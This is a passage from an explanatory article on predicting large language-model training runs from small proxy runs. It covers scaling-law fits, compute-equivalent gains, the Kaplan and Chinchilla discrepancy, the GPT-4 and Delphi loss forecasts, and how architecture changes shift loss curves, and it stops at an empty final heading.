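# Predicting large training runs from small ones when the architecture or optimizer changes

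## Proxy runs, loss curves and the terms used to compare designs

A large language model learns by predicting text. Training software feeds it trillions of words and word fragments, compares its predictions with what came next, and adjusts the model's internal numbers to make later predictions slightly better. Training the largest models takes months on tens of thousands of specialised chips, so developers try to predict the outcome beforehand using *proxy runs*, which use far less compute than the large *target run* they are meant to predict or guide. The evidence for this method is strongest when proxy and target share one *recipe*, which is everything that defines a training run apart from its size, including the architecture (the layout of the model's computations), the optimizer, the data and the rules for choosing settings. But developers often want to change the architecture or the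 optimizer between the small runs and the large one, and it is much less clear how useful the small runs are in that case.

### Why nobody rehearses the target run

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, observed that it is typically feasible to train a large model only once. Cost is much of the reason. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, including roughly $500 million on the final runs of released models. The rest went to scaling experiments, synthetic data, basic research and other work. Time is also a constraint. Epoch AI finds that the training time of frontier models has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020, and argues that runs longer than about nine months make little economic sense because better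 hardware and algorithms arrive in the meantime. A successful full-size trial would also leave no need for a separate target run.

Developers mainly want to predict four things before a large run: the final loss, which is the standard measure of prediction error; which settings to use; whether training will remain stable; and the finished model's capabilities. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) explains that methods that behave predictably across scales were needed mainly because extensive tuning is not feasible at full size. Predictions of capabilities inform decisions about safety and deployment.

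### Size, compute and loss

*Parameters* are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and *tokens* are the words and word fragments its text is split into. The standard architecture, the *transformer*, passes every token through a stack of layers. *Depth* is the number of layers, and *width* is how many numbers represent each token as it moves between layers. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) gives the parameter count of a conventional transformer, excluding its vocabulary tables, as about 12 × depth × width². A model with 48 layers and a width of 1,600 therefore has about 1.5 billion parameters.

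Compute is the amount of arithmetic, counted in floating-point operations (FLOPs). In a *dense* transformer every parameter takes part in processing every token. Each parameter costs one multiplication and one addition when the model makes its prediction, and about twice as much again when the software traces the error back through the layers. That gives six operations per parameter per token, or

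C ≈ 6ND,

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues' model Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, comes to about 5.9 × 10²³ FLOPs. Epoch AI puts Grok 4, a later model from xAI, at about 5 × 10²⁶, some 850 times as much.

The formula can give the wrong compute when designs differ. A *mixture-of-experts* model sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks, so its compute depends on the parameters each token uses (the active parameters), not the total. The model in Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) has 501.3 billion parameters but only 23.4 billion active ones, so using the total would overstate its training compute about 21-fold. The formula also omits the compute that grows with the length of text the model reads at once. For such reasons, *ArchSpace* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues,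 2026), a public platform for testing architectures, measures model size in training FLOPs per token instead of parameters.

The *optimizer* is the rule that turns error information into changes to the parameters. AdamW has been the usual choice for years, and Muon is a newer alternative. The *learning rate* sets how large the changes are. Training wastes compute if the rate is too small and can become unstable if it is too large. The settings a developer chooses, called *hyperparameters*, include the learning rate, the batch size (how much text the model processes between two updates) and weight decay (a steady pull of the parameters towards zero).

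*Loss* is the average error of a model's next-token predictions on text held out from training. The error for each token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A loss of 2 means that the geometric average of these probabilities is about 13.5%, and a loss of 3 means that it is about 5%. Loss also depends on how the tokenizer splits the text, so a fair comparison of two designs requires the same tokenizer and the same test text.

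### Scaling laws

Loss falls smoothly as compute grows, and a *scaling law* is a formula that developers fit to that fall. Kaplan and colleagues used a pure power law, in which loss is proportional to C^(−0.05), while noting that the curve must flatten eventually. The form now in common use builds the flattening in:

L(C) = aC^(−b) + c.

The constant c is the *irreducible loss*, the level the curve approaches as compute grows without limit. It is above zero because text is partly unpredictable even to a perfect model. The *scaling exponent* b sets how fast the rest, the reducible loss, shrinks. Each doubling of compute multiplies the reducible loss by 2^(−b). The coefficient a sets how large the reducible loss is to begin with.

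In principle c depends only on the data, so a new architecture should be able to change a and b but not c. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, make this assumption and use 1.9 for all their models. But c has to be estimated, as a and b do, and the published estimates they list for several large text collections range from 1.68 to 2.01.

A second form separates model size from data. Hoffmann and colleagues proposed

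L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

E is again the irreducible loss. The term A/N^α is the penalty for having a finite number of parameters, and B/D^β is the penalty for training on a finite number of tokens. A and B set the sizes of the two penalties, and α and β determine how quickly they shrink as N and D grow. The original estimates of the constants were faulty, partly because the fitting software stopped too early. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the data points from a published figure and obtained E = 1.817, A = 482, B = 2,085, α = 0.348 and β = 0.366. With these values, Chinchilla's predicted loss is 1.817 + 0.081 + 0.075, or about 1.97. More than nine tenths of this is irreducible, so a better design could reduce only the remaining 0.16.

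If a developer always divides compute between parameters and tokens in the way that minimises loss, the two-variable law reduces to the one-variable law, with b = αβ/(α + β). Besiroglu and colleagues' constants give b ≈ 0.18. This does not conflict with the much smaller exponent of 0.05, because 0.18 describes only the part of the loss above the floor, while 0.05 describes the whole loss.

Simply adding the two penalties may be too crude. *Skaling* (Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues, 2026) raises the sum to a further power k, so that extra parameters and extra data reinforce each other. On the researchers' own runs, this cut the average error for models well beyond the fitted range from 5.2% to 0.7%. They add that frontier laboratories still rely almost exclusively on the law that uses compute alone, which suits developers who keep the ratio of tokens to parameters fixed.

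To fit any of these laws, a developer trains a *scaling ladder*, a series of runs with the same recipe at increasing compute budgets. Wang and colleagues prescribe a ladder of five budgets, from 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ FLOPs. The fitted constants reflect the tuning as well as the design. *How to scale your HEP ML models* (2026), a guide to comparing architectures in particle physics, points out that they depend on how the developer picks the hyperparameters at each size, and that a badly tuned schedule can bias them heavily.

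### Compute-equivalent gain

Suppose that a new design reaches a loss of 2.50 where the old one reached 2.55. To judge whether that is a lot, researchers convert the difference into compute. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, introduced the term *compute-equivalent gain* for this, originally to value improvements added after training. One measures what the new method achieves with compute C, estimates the compute C′ that the old method would need to do equally well, and takes the ratio C′/C. A gain of 5 means that the new method is worth as much as five times the compute. In terms of loss curves, with g for the gain,

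L_new(C) = L_old(g × C).

Gundlach and colleagues treat the gain as a function of compute, f(C), because it may differ between small and large runs. They define it from the old method's budget, so if the old method uses compute C, the new one needs C/f(C) to match it. Starting from the new method's budget instead gives the same number if the gain is constant. If the gain varies with compute, the two conventions measure it at different points on the curve and can give different numbers, so a gain quoted without a budget is ambiguous.

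*LeRoPE* (2026), a paper on how models encode the positions of tokens, calls this gain a "compute multiplier" and warns of a bias in measuring it from a ladder. Because the loss curve is bowed, joining the old method's widely spaced runs with straight lines overstates its loss between them and so inflates the gain.

The gain in compute can stay constant while the gap in loss narrows, so a narrowing gap is not by itself evidence that an advantage is fading. Suppose the two designs have the same c and b and differ only in their coefficients, a_old and a_new. The gain is then (a_old/a_new)^(1/b) at every budget, but the difference in loss is (a_old − a_new)C^(−b), which shrinks towards zero as compute grows. *Nested Sparsity for Scalable Pretraining and Continual Learning* (2026) derives this result for a new architecture and a mixture-of-experts baseline with nearly equal exponents. The measured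 gain is between 1.13 and 1.29, with no trend over four scales.

### What a small difference in loss is worth

Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, give a rule of thumb for converting changes in loss into changes in compute. If loss follows a pure power law in compute with exponent −b, a small relative change in loss corresponds to a relative change in compute 1/b times as large. With b = 0.05, a 2% change in loss corresponds to a change of about 40% in compute. This is a linear approximation. Under the exact power law, lowering the loss by 2% takes 0.98^(−20) ≈ 1.5 times the compute, and using about a third less compute raises the loss by 2%.

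A law with an irreducible term c converts loss to compute differently, because more compute reduces only the part of the loss above c. The multiplier becomes (1/b) × L/(L − c), which rises as the loss approaches c. With Besiroglu and colleagues' constants, the predicted loss at 10²⁰ FLOPs is about 2.55, and lowering it by 2% takes 1.5 times the compute, the same as under the pure power law. At Chinchilla's budget, a 2% reduction removes a quarter of the remaining reducible loss and takes about five times the compute. Converting loss to compute at large scale therefore depends heavily on c, which is hard to estimate.

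These figures mean that comparing designs requires high precision. Qiu and colleagues measured compute gains of about 1.4 times for three newer optimizers over AdamW. Under the pure power law with an exponent of 0.05, this is a difference in loss of only 1.7%, which a poorly chosen learning rate could hide or create. According to MIT News' *How to build AI scaling laws for efficient LLM training*, researchers who fitted more than 1,000 scaling laws to published models concluded that an error of about 4% is the best one can expect, given the random variation between runs, and that errors of up to 20% can still be useful for decisions. Under the same power law, a 4% error amounts to a factor of about 2.2 in compute, so a forecast good enough for planning a budget can still be useless for choosing between two optimizers. Errors are much smaller within a single, carefully tuned ladder. Wang and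 colleagues' laws miss the best loss at each size and budget by about 0.2%, though they fitted the laws to these same runs.

### How a proxy can differ from its target

In the simplest case, the target run has more parameters and trains on more tokens than the proxy runs, and everything else stays the same, including the numerical values of the settings. The forecast then assumes only that the fitted curve continues.

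Keeping settings fixed across model sizes is rarely a good idea, since the best learning rate usually falls as models grow. Developers therefore often rescale settings by a rule, such as maximal update parametrization (μP), which adjusts initialization and learning rates to a model's width. The recipe still counts as the same because the rule is part of it, but the forecast then assumes that the rule also works at the target's size. If it doesn't, the large model trains with poor settings and its loss is higher than the curve predicts. Someone looking only at the loss could mistake this for a failure of the scaling law.

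When the design changes between the proxies and the target, a and b may take new values, the best settings may change, and the old scaling rule may not apply. For example, the proxies might be dense transformers trained with AdamW, and the target a mixture-of-experts model trained with Muon. In *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research*, König, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026) similarly separate prediction across scale from prediction across recipes. They find many successes across scale, especially for loss, but many cases in which predictability breaks down across recipes.

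How much a design change matters depends on when it is made. If a developer trains small runs with the change and fits a new curve to them, the new recipe has its own ladder, and the target run differs from that ladder only in size and rescaled settings. The new ladder may still borrow settings from the old one. ArchSpace lets contributors reuse the baseline's model sizes, learning rates and batch sizes, search again over sizes only, or retune everything, with each option requiring more compute than the last. Borrowed settings are reasonable for a design close to the baseline, but for a more distant one, the results may reflect poorly matched settings as well as the design itself.

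If the developer changes the architecture or optimizer after fitting the forecast, the curve describes a model that nobody will train. The developer can try to correct the forecast by taking a compute-equivalent gain from elsewhere, say 1.4 for a new optimizer, and reading the old curve at 1.4 times the planned compute. This assumes the gain carries over to the developer's architecture, data and scale, which none of the developer's own runs has tested. Running a new ladder would test whether it carries over to the architecture and data. For scale, König and colleagues hold that small runs are never sufficient by themselves, and that only further experiments at a larger scale can verify the extrapolation.

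## Extrapolating the final loss when the recipe stays fixed

When the small and large runs share a recipe, forecasting the final loss means fitting a curve to the small runs and extrapolating it to a much larger compute budget. OpenAI did this for GPT-4 across a factor of 10,000 in compute, and the open project Marin has since done it publicly across a factor of about 300. Both forecasts were close to the actual loss. But several curves can fit the same small runs and predict different losses for the large one, and changing the architecture or optimizer adds a further difficulty.

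### From a ladder to a forecast

The developer first settles the recipe and picks a few compute budgets for the ladder, usually spaced by equal factors. Each budget C fixes only the product of parameters N and tokens D, through C ≈ 6ND, so the developer must still choose how to split it. With 10²⁰ FLOPs, a model with 200 million parameters can train on 83 billion tokens, and its predicted loss is 2.65 under the constants that Besiroglu and colleagues fitted to Hoffmann and colleagues' data. A model with 5 billion parameters can train on only 3.3 billion tokens, for a predicted loss of 2.71. The best split is about 850 million parameters and 20 billion tokens, with a predicted loss of 2.55.

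A developer with a new recipe doesn't know the constants and has to find the best split by training. Czech, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2*, describe the most common procedure, which Hoffmann and colleagues introduced. At each budget the developer trains models of several sizes, giving each one the number of tokens that uses up the budget. Plotted against the logarithm of model size, their losses form a U-shaped *IsoFLOP curve* (a curve of equal compute). The developer fits a parabola to it and takes the lowest point as the best size, N*. A straight line through log N* against log C then gives the exponent a in

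N* ∝ C^a,

and extending the line to the target's budget gives the target's size. The number of tokens follows from C = 6ND.

To predict the loss, the developer can take the lowest loss at each budget and fit the one-variable law to these points, or fit all five constants of the two-variable law, L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β, to every run at once. The second option needs runs with different ratios of tokens to parameters. If every run used 20 tokens per parameter, the two penalties would be A/N^α and (B/20^β)/N^β. When α and β are nearly equal, as they are in Besiroglu and colleagues' fit, such runs determine little more than the sum A + B/20^β, and many pairs of A and B fit about equally well. This would not hurt a forecast at 20 tokens per parameter, but a forecast at 100 could be far off.

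The parabola is an approximation, since a real IsoFLOP curve is lopsided unless α equals β. Czech and colleagues generated noise-free data from Hoffmann and colleagues' published law and ran the procedure on it. When model sizes ranged from a sixteenth to 16 times the optimum, the slope of the line was right but its intercept was off by 4.1%. When sizes ranged only from half to double the optimum, the intercept was off by 0.3%. Real ladders have further faults, such as sizes that are not centred on the optimum. Czech and colleagues also recovered the data points for Meta's Llama 3 from a published figure, and found that the parabola method gives an optimal token count about 60% higher than a direct fit of the two-variable law does. Training on that many tokens would waste 6.5% of the compute at the budget of the largest Llama 3 model, 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOPs. The loss would rise only slightly, because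 the IsoFLOP curve is nearly flat around its minimum. If loss is proportional to C^(−0.05), losing 6.5% of the compute raises it by about 0.3%.

The developer should record the recipe, the fitted constants and the predicted loss before the target run produces any results. Curve fitting leaves many choices open, such as which runs to drop, how to count parameters, how to weight errors and what starting values to use for the fit. Someone who already knows the target's loss can easily settle, in good faith, on the choices that reproduce it. Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025), in *(Mis)Fitting*, surveyed 51 papers on scaling laws and found that only 28 described how they fitted their curves and only 19 supplied the analysis code. Their own fits showed that such choices can change a study's conclusions.

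### The GPT-4 forecast

In 2023, OpenAI published the best-known forecast of this kind, a prediction of GPT-4's final loss. OpenAI fitted the one-variable law, with an irreducible term, to small models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It made the prediction shortly after GPT-4's training began, without using any partial results from the run.

It predicted the loss on OpenAI's internal codebase, which was not in the training data, so the model could not have memorised it. But the result covers only one kind of text. A fit to general prose would have had different constants, and the published evidence doesn't show how well that fit would have extrapolated.

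OpenAI's condition was that the small models were "trained using the same methodology" as GPT-4. Outsiders cannot check how strictly it kept to this. The company withheld the architecture, the model's size, the training compute, the hardware, the construction of the dataset and the training method, citing competition and safety. The published plot scales compute so that GPT-4 sits at 1. OpenAI did not give the fitted constants or the size of the error, only the plot and the statement that the law predicted the final loss "with high accuracy". The forecast is good evidence that a laboratory with a stable recipe can extrapolate its loss across four orders of magnitude. It gives no information about which changes of recipe the method would survive. (OpenAI also forecast results on a coding benchmark, which is a harder problem.)

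### Delphi, a forecast in the open

Marin released the Delphi suite of models in May 2026, along with the recipe, training data sources and checkpoints. According to Marin's *About Delphi*, the model card of the largest run, all the models are dense transformers that follow the design of Alibaba's Qwen 3 family. They share a data mixture, an optimizer (AdamH, a variant of Adam that keeps the overall size of each weight matrix constant) and a schedule in which the learning rate rises over the first 10% of training and falls to zero over the last 20%. A fixed rule rescales the learning rate and other settings for each run.

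The ladder covers budgets from 3 × 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²⁰ FLOPs and includes models far from the best split between parameters and tokens. Marin's *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens* documents one at the top budget, with 6.7 billion parameters trained on only 7 billion tokens, about one per parameter. The target run had 25 billion parameters and 628 billion tokens, about 25 per parameter, and used 10²³ FLOPs, about 333 times the ladder's top budget. Marin registered its forecast in advance, and the final loss came within 0.2% of it.

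An error of 0.2% in loss corresponds to an error of about 4% in compute if loss is proportional to C^(−0.05), and about 11% with Besiroglu and colleagues' constants. The conversion is rough because those constants come from other data. Even so, a forecast this precise could be used to distinguish an optimizer with a compute-equivalent gain of 1.4 from one with no gain. However, the forecast was compared with only a single run at the largest budget, which could have landed close partly by luck.

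*Meta Models* (Li and Liu, October 2026) used Delphi to compare forecasting methods, with 81 small runs as evidence and seven larger ones as the test: three at 10²¹ FLOPs, three at 10²² and the one at 10²³. Marin's own forecast missed the seven final losses by 0.0182 on average. Li and Liu's fit of the two-variable law to the 81 runs missed by 0.149, about eight times as much. At a loss of 2.5, that would be a 6% error, which is too large for comparing designs. XGBoost, a standard machine-learning method for tabular data, missed by 0.128. A language model that other researchers had fine-tuned to predict training results did worst, missing by 0.204.

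The lowest average error, 0.0093, came from TabPFN, a pretrained model that fills in missing values in a table by comparing incomplete rows with complete ones. Li and Liu first fitted the two-variable law, then had TabPFN predict how far each run would deviate from it. When TabPFN predicted the loss directly, its error rose to 0.053. So although the two-variable law forecast poorly here by itself, it supplied a trend that the more flexible method needed to extrapolate beyond the range of its examples.

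The average also doesn't show how quickly the errors grew. TabPFN missed by 0.005 at 10²¹ FLOPs, 0.006 at 10²² and 0.032 at 10²³. If Marin's figure of 0.2% refers to the same test loss, its error on the largest run was well under 0.01, and its forecast was more accurate than TabPFN's where the extrapolation was longest. Marin also committed to its forecast beforehand, whereas Li and Liu made this comparison after the results were public. So even with a fixed recipe, the same small runs can lead to very good or very bad forecasts of the same target.

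### Curves that agree on the ladder and separate beyond it

Two formulas can fit a ladder equally well and still disagree about the target. Let x be compute relative to the smallest run, and suppose that the ladder extends from x = 1 to x = 100. Consider

L₁(x) = 1.7 + 1.3x^(−0.08) and L₂(x) = 1.5 + 1.5x^(−0.0675).

| Relative compute x | L₁ | L₂ | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.000 | 3.000 | 0 |
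| 10 | 2.781 | 2.784 | 0.1% |
| 100 | 2.599 | 2.599 | less than 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 2.448 | 2.441 | 0.3% |
| 10,000 | 2.322 | 2.306 | 0.7% |
| 100,000 | 2.218 | 2.190 | 1.3% |

Within the ladder, the curves never differ by more than about 0.1%, which ordinary variation between runs could hide. At x = 100,000, a thousand times beyond the largest run, L₁ gives 2.22 and L₂ gives 2.19, and a model that followed L₁ would need twice the compute to reach the loss L₂ predicts. This happens because, over a limited range, a higher irreducible loss with a larger exponent produces nearly the same curve as a lower irreducible loss with a smaller exponent. Only runs at much larger budgets can distinguish the two.

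The same trade-off appears in real data. In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, Porian, Wortsman and colleagues fitted the one-variable law to well-tuned runs of up to about 2.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs and estimated an irreducible loss of 2.01. Adding one measurement lowered the estimate to 1.78, and adding two lowered it to 1.68, while the exponent fell from 0.106 to 0.092. They then trained a 901-million-parameter model at about 8 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs, and its loss of 2.943 was within the predicted trend. That run used only about three times the compute of the largest ladder budget, too little to show which fit was right. At Chinchilla's budget of 5.9 × 10²³ FLOPs, the three fits give losses of roughly 2.40, 2.29 and 2.25.

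A close fit to the ladder is therefore weak evidence for a forecast. A better test is to hold out the runs that used the most compute, fit the law to the rest and see how well it predicts the held-out losses. Li and Maddison (2026), in *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System*, applied this test to Hoffmann and colleagues' IsoFLOP runs, the data behind the two-variable law. The law described all the runs well, including the largest, when fitted to the full set, but its predictions were noticeably worse when it was fitted only to lower-compute runs, with a 50-fold gap in compute between those and the largest held-out run. The errors grew as the gap widened.

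Li and Maddison propose a different formula, which treats training as a noisy descent into a many-dimensional bowl whose directions range from steep to almost flat, following power laws. A larger model can move in more of these directions, more updates bring it closer to the bottom, and larger batches reduce the noise. The predicted loss is the sum of the irreducible loss and three errors, which come from directions the model lacks, unfinished descent, and noise. The two-variable law has no noise term, so it cannot represent the effect of batch size. In their experiments, on models of up to 2 billion parameters and budgets of up to 6 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs, the new formula extrapolated better than the two-variable law over ranges of up to 1,000-fold. These budgets are small compared with a frontier run's, and the formula has up to eight constants to estimate instead of five.

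Li and colleagues found no consensus on how many orders of magnitude developers can extrapolate a scaling law, and only 13 of the 51 papers in their survey trained models with more than 2 billion parameters. The GPT-4 and Delphi forecasts show that long extrapolations can succeed, but we can't estimate a success rate from them, since a developer whose forecast failed would have less reason to publish it.

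### Why Kaplan and Hoffmann disagreed about model size

The most expensive known mistake in extrapolation was in how to split compute between model size and data, rather than in predicting the loss. Kaplan and colleagues concluded in 2020 that the best model size grows as C^0.73, where C is compute, and the number of tokens as C^0.27. Hoffmann and colleagues found in 2022 that both should grow as about C^0.5. With 100 times the compute, the 2020 rule gives a model 29 times as large trained on only 3.5 times the data, while the 2022 rule gives about 10 times as much of each. The 2020 rule influenced the size of GPT-3 and several later models. Hoffmann and colleagues used their own rule to build Chinchilla, which outperformed larger models trained with similar compute.

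Both groups had trained transformers on text and fitted power laws, so it was unclear why they disagreed. Hoffmann and colleagues suspected the learning-rate schedule, which Kaplan and colleagues had not matched to the length of each run. Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, found a simpler cause, which is that the two groups counted parameters differently. Kaplan and colleagues left out the vocabulary tables, whose share of the model shrinks as the model grows. By Pearce and Song's formula, a model with 1 million parameters outside the tables has 5.7 million in total, and one with 10 million outside them has 20 million. Kaplan and colleagues' count rises tenfold between these two models, but the full count rises only 3.5-fold. Leaving out the tables therefore makes the best size for small models appear to grow much faster with compute than it does.

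To check this, Pearce and Song generated artificial training curves from the two-variable law for models of the sizes that Kaplan and colleagues had used, and counted parameters as they had. The exponent was 0.78 with Besiroglu and colleagues' constants and 0.74 with the original ones, close to the published 0.73. Pearce and Song also trained five real models with 0.8 to 4.6 million parameters. The exponent was 0.49 when they counted all parameters and 0.74 when they left out the embedding tables. The tables are a negligible share of the parameters in large models, so both counts should give the same exponent there. The error came from extrapolating from small models with an incomplete parameter count.

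Porian and colleagues made more than 900 training runs with larger models, from 5 to 901 million parameters. They began with a close imitation of Kaplan and colleagues' setup and corrected it in stages. The imitation gave an exponent close to 0.88, which was Kaplan and colleagues' raw value before an adjustment for batch size lowered it to 0.73. Each fit also implies a best model size at the compute budget of Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters.

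| Setup | Exponent for model size | Best size at Chinchilla's budget |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of Kaplan and colleagues | 0.835 | 3 trillion |
| Output layer included in compute | 0.706 | 787 billion |
| Warmup shortened for small models | 0.602 | 292 billion |
| Learning-rate decay matched to each run | 0.571 | 183 billion |
| Settings tuned for each size, no decay | 0.497 | 77 billion |

The output layer turns the model's final numbers into a probability for every item in the vocabulary. Leaving it out understated the compute by about 10% for the larger models but about 90% for the smallest.

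*Warmup* is the opening phase of training, in which the learning rate climbs to its full value. Kaplan and colleagues warmed up every model for 3,000 updates, or about 1.6 billion tokens. The smallest models should have stopped training before warmup ended, but they had to continue past that point to get out of it. This made the best number of tokens look too high at low compute budgets, so it seemed to grow too slowly with compute, and the best model size seemed to grow too fast.

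Matching the learning rate decay to the length of each run, as Hoffmann and colleagues had in mind, lowered the exponent only from 0.602 to 0.571. Tuning had a larger effect. The small models had been trained for only a few hundred updates because all models used the same batch size of about 524,000 tokens. When Porian and colleagues chose the batch size, the learning rate and one of AdamW's averaging constants separately for each model size, the exponent fell to 0.497, even though they kept the learning rate constant after warmup.

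These errors would not have been obvious from the plots. In all five setups, a straight line explained more than 99% of the variation in the best model size, and the fit was as good for the least accurate setup as for the most accurate one. Kaplan and colleagues also had not changed their recipe in any obvious way between small and large models. They had kept some of its settings the same at every size, but those settings suited large models better than small ones.

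Poor settings of this kind also distort loss forecasts. In Porian and colleagues' runs, the shorter warmup and the tuning each reduced the loss by up to 0.5 at the smallest budgets, but by very little at the largest. Without these corrections, a ladder's loss starts too high and falls too steeply, so extrapolating it predicts a lower loss than the target run will reach. The benefit of learning-rate decay instead grows with compute, and a ladder that omits it will overstate the loss of a target run that uses it. The one-variable law extrapolated well for the tuned runs and poorly for the other setups. Porian and colleagues suggest that a predictable loss curve may be a sign that the settings are close to the best at every size.

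## How an architecture change alters the loss curve

When a developer changes the architecture and trains a new ladder, the new loss curve can differ in the coefficient a, the scaling exponent b or the irreducible loss c of the one-variable law, L(C) = aC^(−b) + c. Small runs can measure a change in a, because it has the same effect as multiplying compute by a fixed factor at every scale. Changes in b and c matter more as compute grows, so they are hard to detect in small runs, and the design that does better in those runs may do worse at the target's size.

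### Coefficient, exponent and irreducible loss

If an architecture change alters only the coefficient a in the loss curve, one precise comparison at a small compute budget gives the compute-equivalent gain for the target run. Runs at other budgets are needed only to check that the gain is constant.

If b changes too, the gain depends on compute. Setting L_new(C) equal to L_old(g × C), with the same c in both curves, gives

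g(C) = (a_old/a_new)^(1/b_old) × C^(b_new/b_old − 1).

The ratio of the exponents sets how fast the gain grows. If the new exponent is 10% larger, each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the gain by 10^0.1, or about 1.26. The design with the larger exponent eventually overtakes the other, though perhaps only with more compute than anyone can buy.

A change in c, the irreducible loss, is the hardest to detect. Suppose a new design raises c by 0.02 and changes nothing else. With Besiroglu and colleagues' constants, the new design trained with 10²⁰ FLOPs matches the old design trained with 0.86 times as much compute. At Chinchilla's budget, that factor falls to about half because little reducible loss remains. With enough compute, the old design reaches losses that the new one cannot, so the gain is no longer defined.

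In principle c depends only on the data, but a fitted c can include other things. Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, count mislabelled examples and other obstacles to generalization as part of this floor. Researchers therefore set c in different ways. Gundlach and colleagues chose their common value after separate fits to old transformers, new transformers and an older type of network all gave values close to 1.9. Chen, Vegesna and colleagues (2026), in *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents*, estimated c on a standard transformer and used that value for every variant. Wang and colleagues estimate it separately for each architecture. A shared c makes exponents easier to compare, but if the floors really differ, that difference will appear in the fitted exponents instead. Separate estimates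 avoid this problem, but because c and b trade off in the fit, two designs with the same true exponent may get different fitted ones.

The separate exponents for parameters and data are hard to compare between architectures, even when studies define them the same way. *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?* (2026), which studies models that pass text through the same layers several times, points out that a reused parameter takes part in more computation than an ordinary one, so "number of parameters" means something different in each design. The lowest loss at each compute budget can still be compared between architectures.

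### Two curves that cross

Suppose two designs have the same irreducible loss, and let x be compute divided by 10¹⁸ FLOPs. Design A's reducible loss is x^(−0.050), and design B's is 1.02x^(−0.055).

| Compute (FLOPs) | Reducible loss, A | Reducible loss, B | B's compute is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁸ | 1.000 | 1.020 | 0.67 times A's |
| 10¹⁹ | 0.891 | 0.899 | 0.85 times A's |
| 10²⁰ | 0.794 | 0.792 | 1.07 times A's |
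| 10²² | 0.631 | 0.615 | 1.7 times A's |
| 10²⁴ | 0.501 | 0.477 | 2.7 times A's |

At 10¹⁸ FLOPs, A can match B's loss with a third less compute. The curves cross near 5 × 10¹⁹, and at 10²⁴ A would need about 2.7 times B's compute to match it. A developer who tested both designs only at 10¹⁸ and 10¹⁹ would therefore reject B, while testing only at 10²⁰ would suggest that the designs perform about equally well.

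The exponents differ by only 0.005. Over a ladder from 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ FLOPs, that changes the ratio of the two reducible losses by 2.3%, or about 0.02 in loss. An error of that size at one end of the ladder could hide the difference or create a false one. The extrapolation is also very sensitive to the exponent. B's gain at 10²⁴ FLOPs would be 1.5 if its exponent were 0.053 instead of 0.055, and 4.7 if it were 0.057.

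### Transformers and LSTMs

Some of the best evidence that an architecture can change the exponent comes from comparing transformers with the design they replaced, the *long short-term memory* network, or LSTM. An LSTM reads text one token at a time and carries forward a fixed-size summary, whereas a transformer can look back at every earlier token in its input. In the revised version of their study, Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and two kinds of transformer on the same web text. The "modern" transformer had current components. For the "retro" one, they reversed four changes made since 2017: the activation function (the non-linear step inside each layer), normalization, position encoding and the learning-rate schedule. They tuned the learning rate separately for each family.

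The fitted exponents for the reducible loss were 0.093 for modern transformers, 0.089 for retro transformers and 0.067 for LSTMs. The gap between LSTMs and modern transformers therefore widens with scale. An LSTM needs 7.9 times the compute of a modern transformer to reach a reducible loss of 3.4, and 29 times to reach 2.5.

These models were very small, with 1.6 to 29 million parameters for the transformers and 1.6 to 20.5 million for the LSTMs. At 40 tokens per parameter, the largest transformer run used about 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOPs and the largest LSTM run about 10¹⁷, by the rule C ≈ 6ND. Even the two published ratios rely partly on extrapolated curves. The fits start at 10¹⁶ FLOPs, but a transformer reaches the easier threshold at about 10¹⁵, and the fitted LSTM curve reaches the harder one only at roughly 8 × 10¹⁷, beyond the largest LSTM run. At the easier threshold, the ratio was 7.9 using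 the fits but 5.9 using individual training curves.

Most of the historical conclusions depend on a much longer extrapolation. Gundlach and colleagues put the gap at about 77 times for the compute budgets of 2017. For 2023 they use a budget of 1.3 × 10²² FLOPs, some 65,000 times their largest run, and estimate that moving from LSTMs to early transformers gave a gain of 352 times. Together with other improvements, including the later correction of Kaplan and colleagues' rule for model size, this gives a total gain of 3,360 times. Ho and colleagues had earlier estimated a gain of 22,000 times between 2012 and 2023. If the difference between the LSTM and transformer exponents were 25% smaller or larger, with the loss at 10¹⁶ FLOPs held fixed, the total would range from 485 to 35,860 times. The experiments are much stronger evidence that the gap grows with compute than they are for any particular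 2023 figure.

Gundlach and colleagues consider the exponents of the old and new transformers nearly identical, and conclude that the changes since 2017 mostly gave a constant gain. The two exponents are much closer to each other than to the LSTM's, but their difference of 0.004, if real, would double the modern transformer's gain between 10¹⁵ and 10²² FLOPs. The statistical uncertainty of each exponent is at most 0.001, but the researchers expect larger errors from tuning, the choice of c and the data. Their results therefore rule out a large change in exponent among transformers, but not a smaller one that would still matter to a developer.

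### Gains that do not multiply

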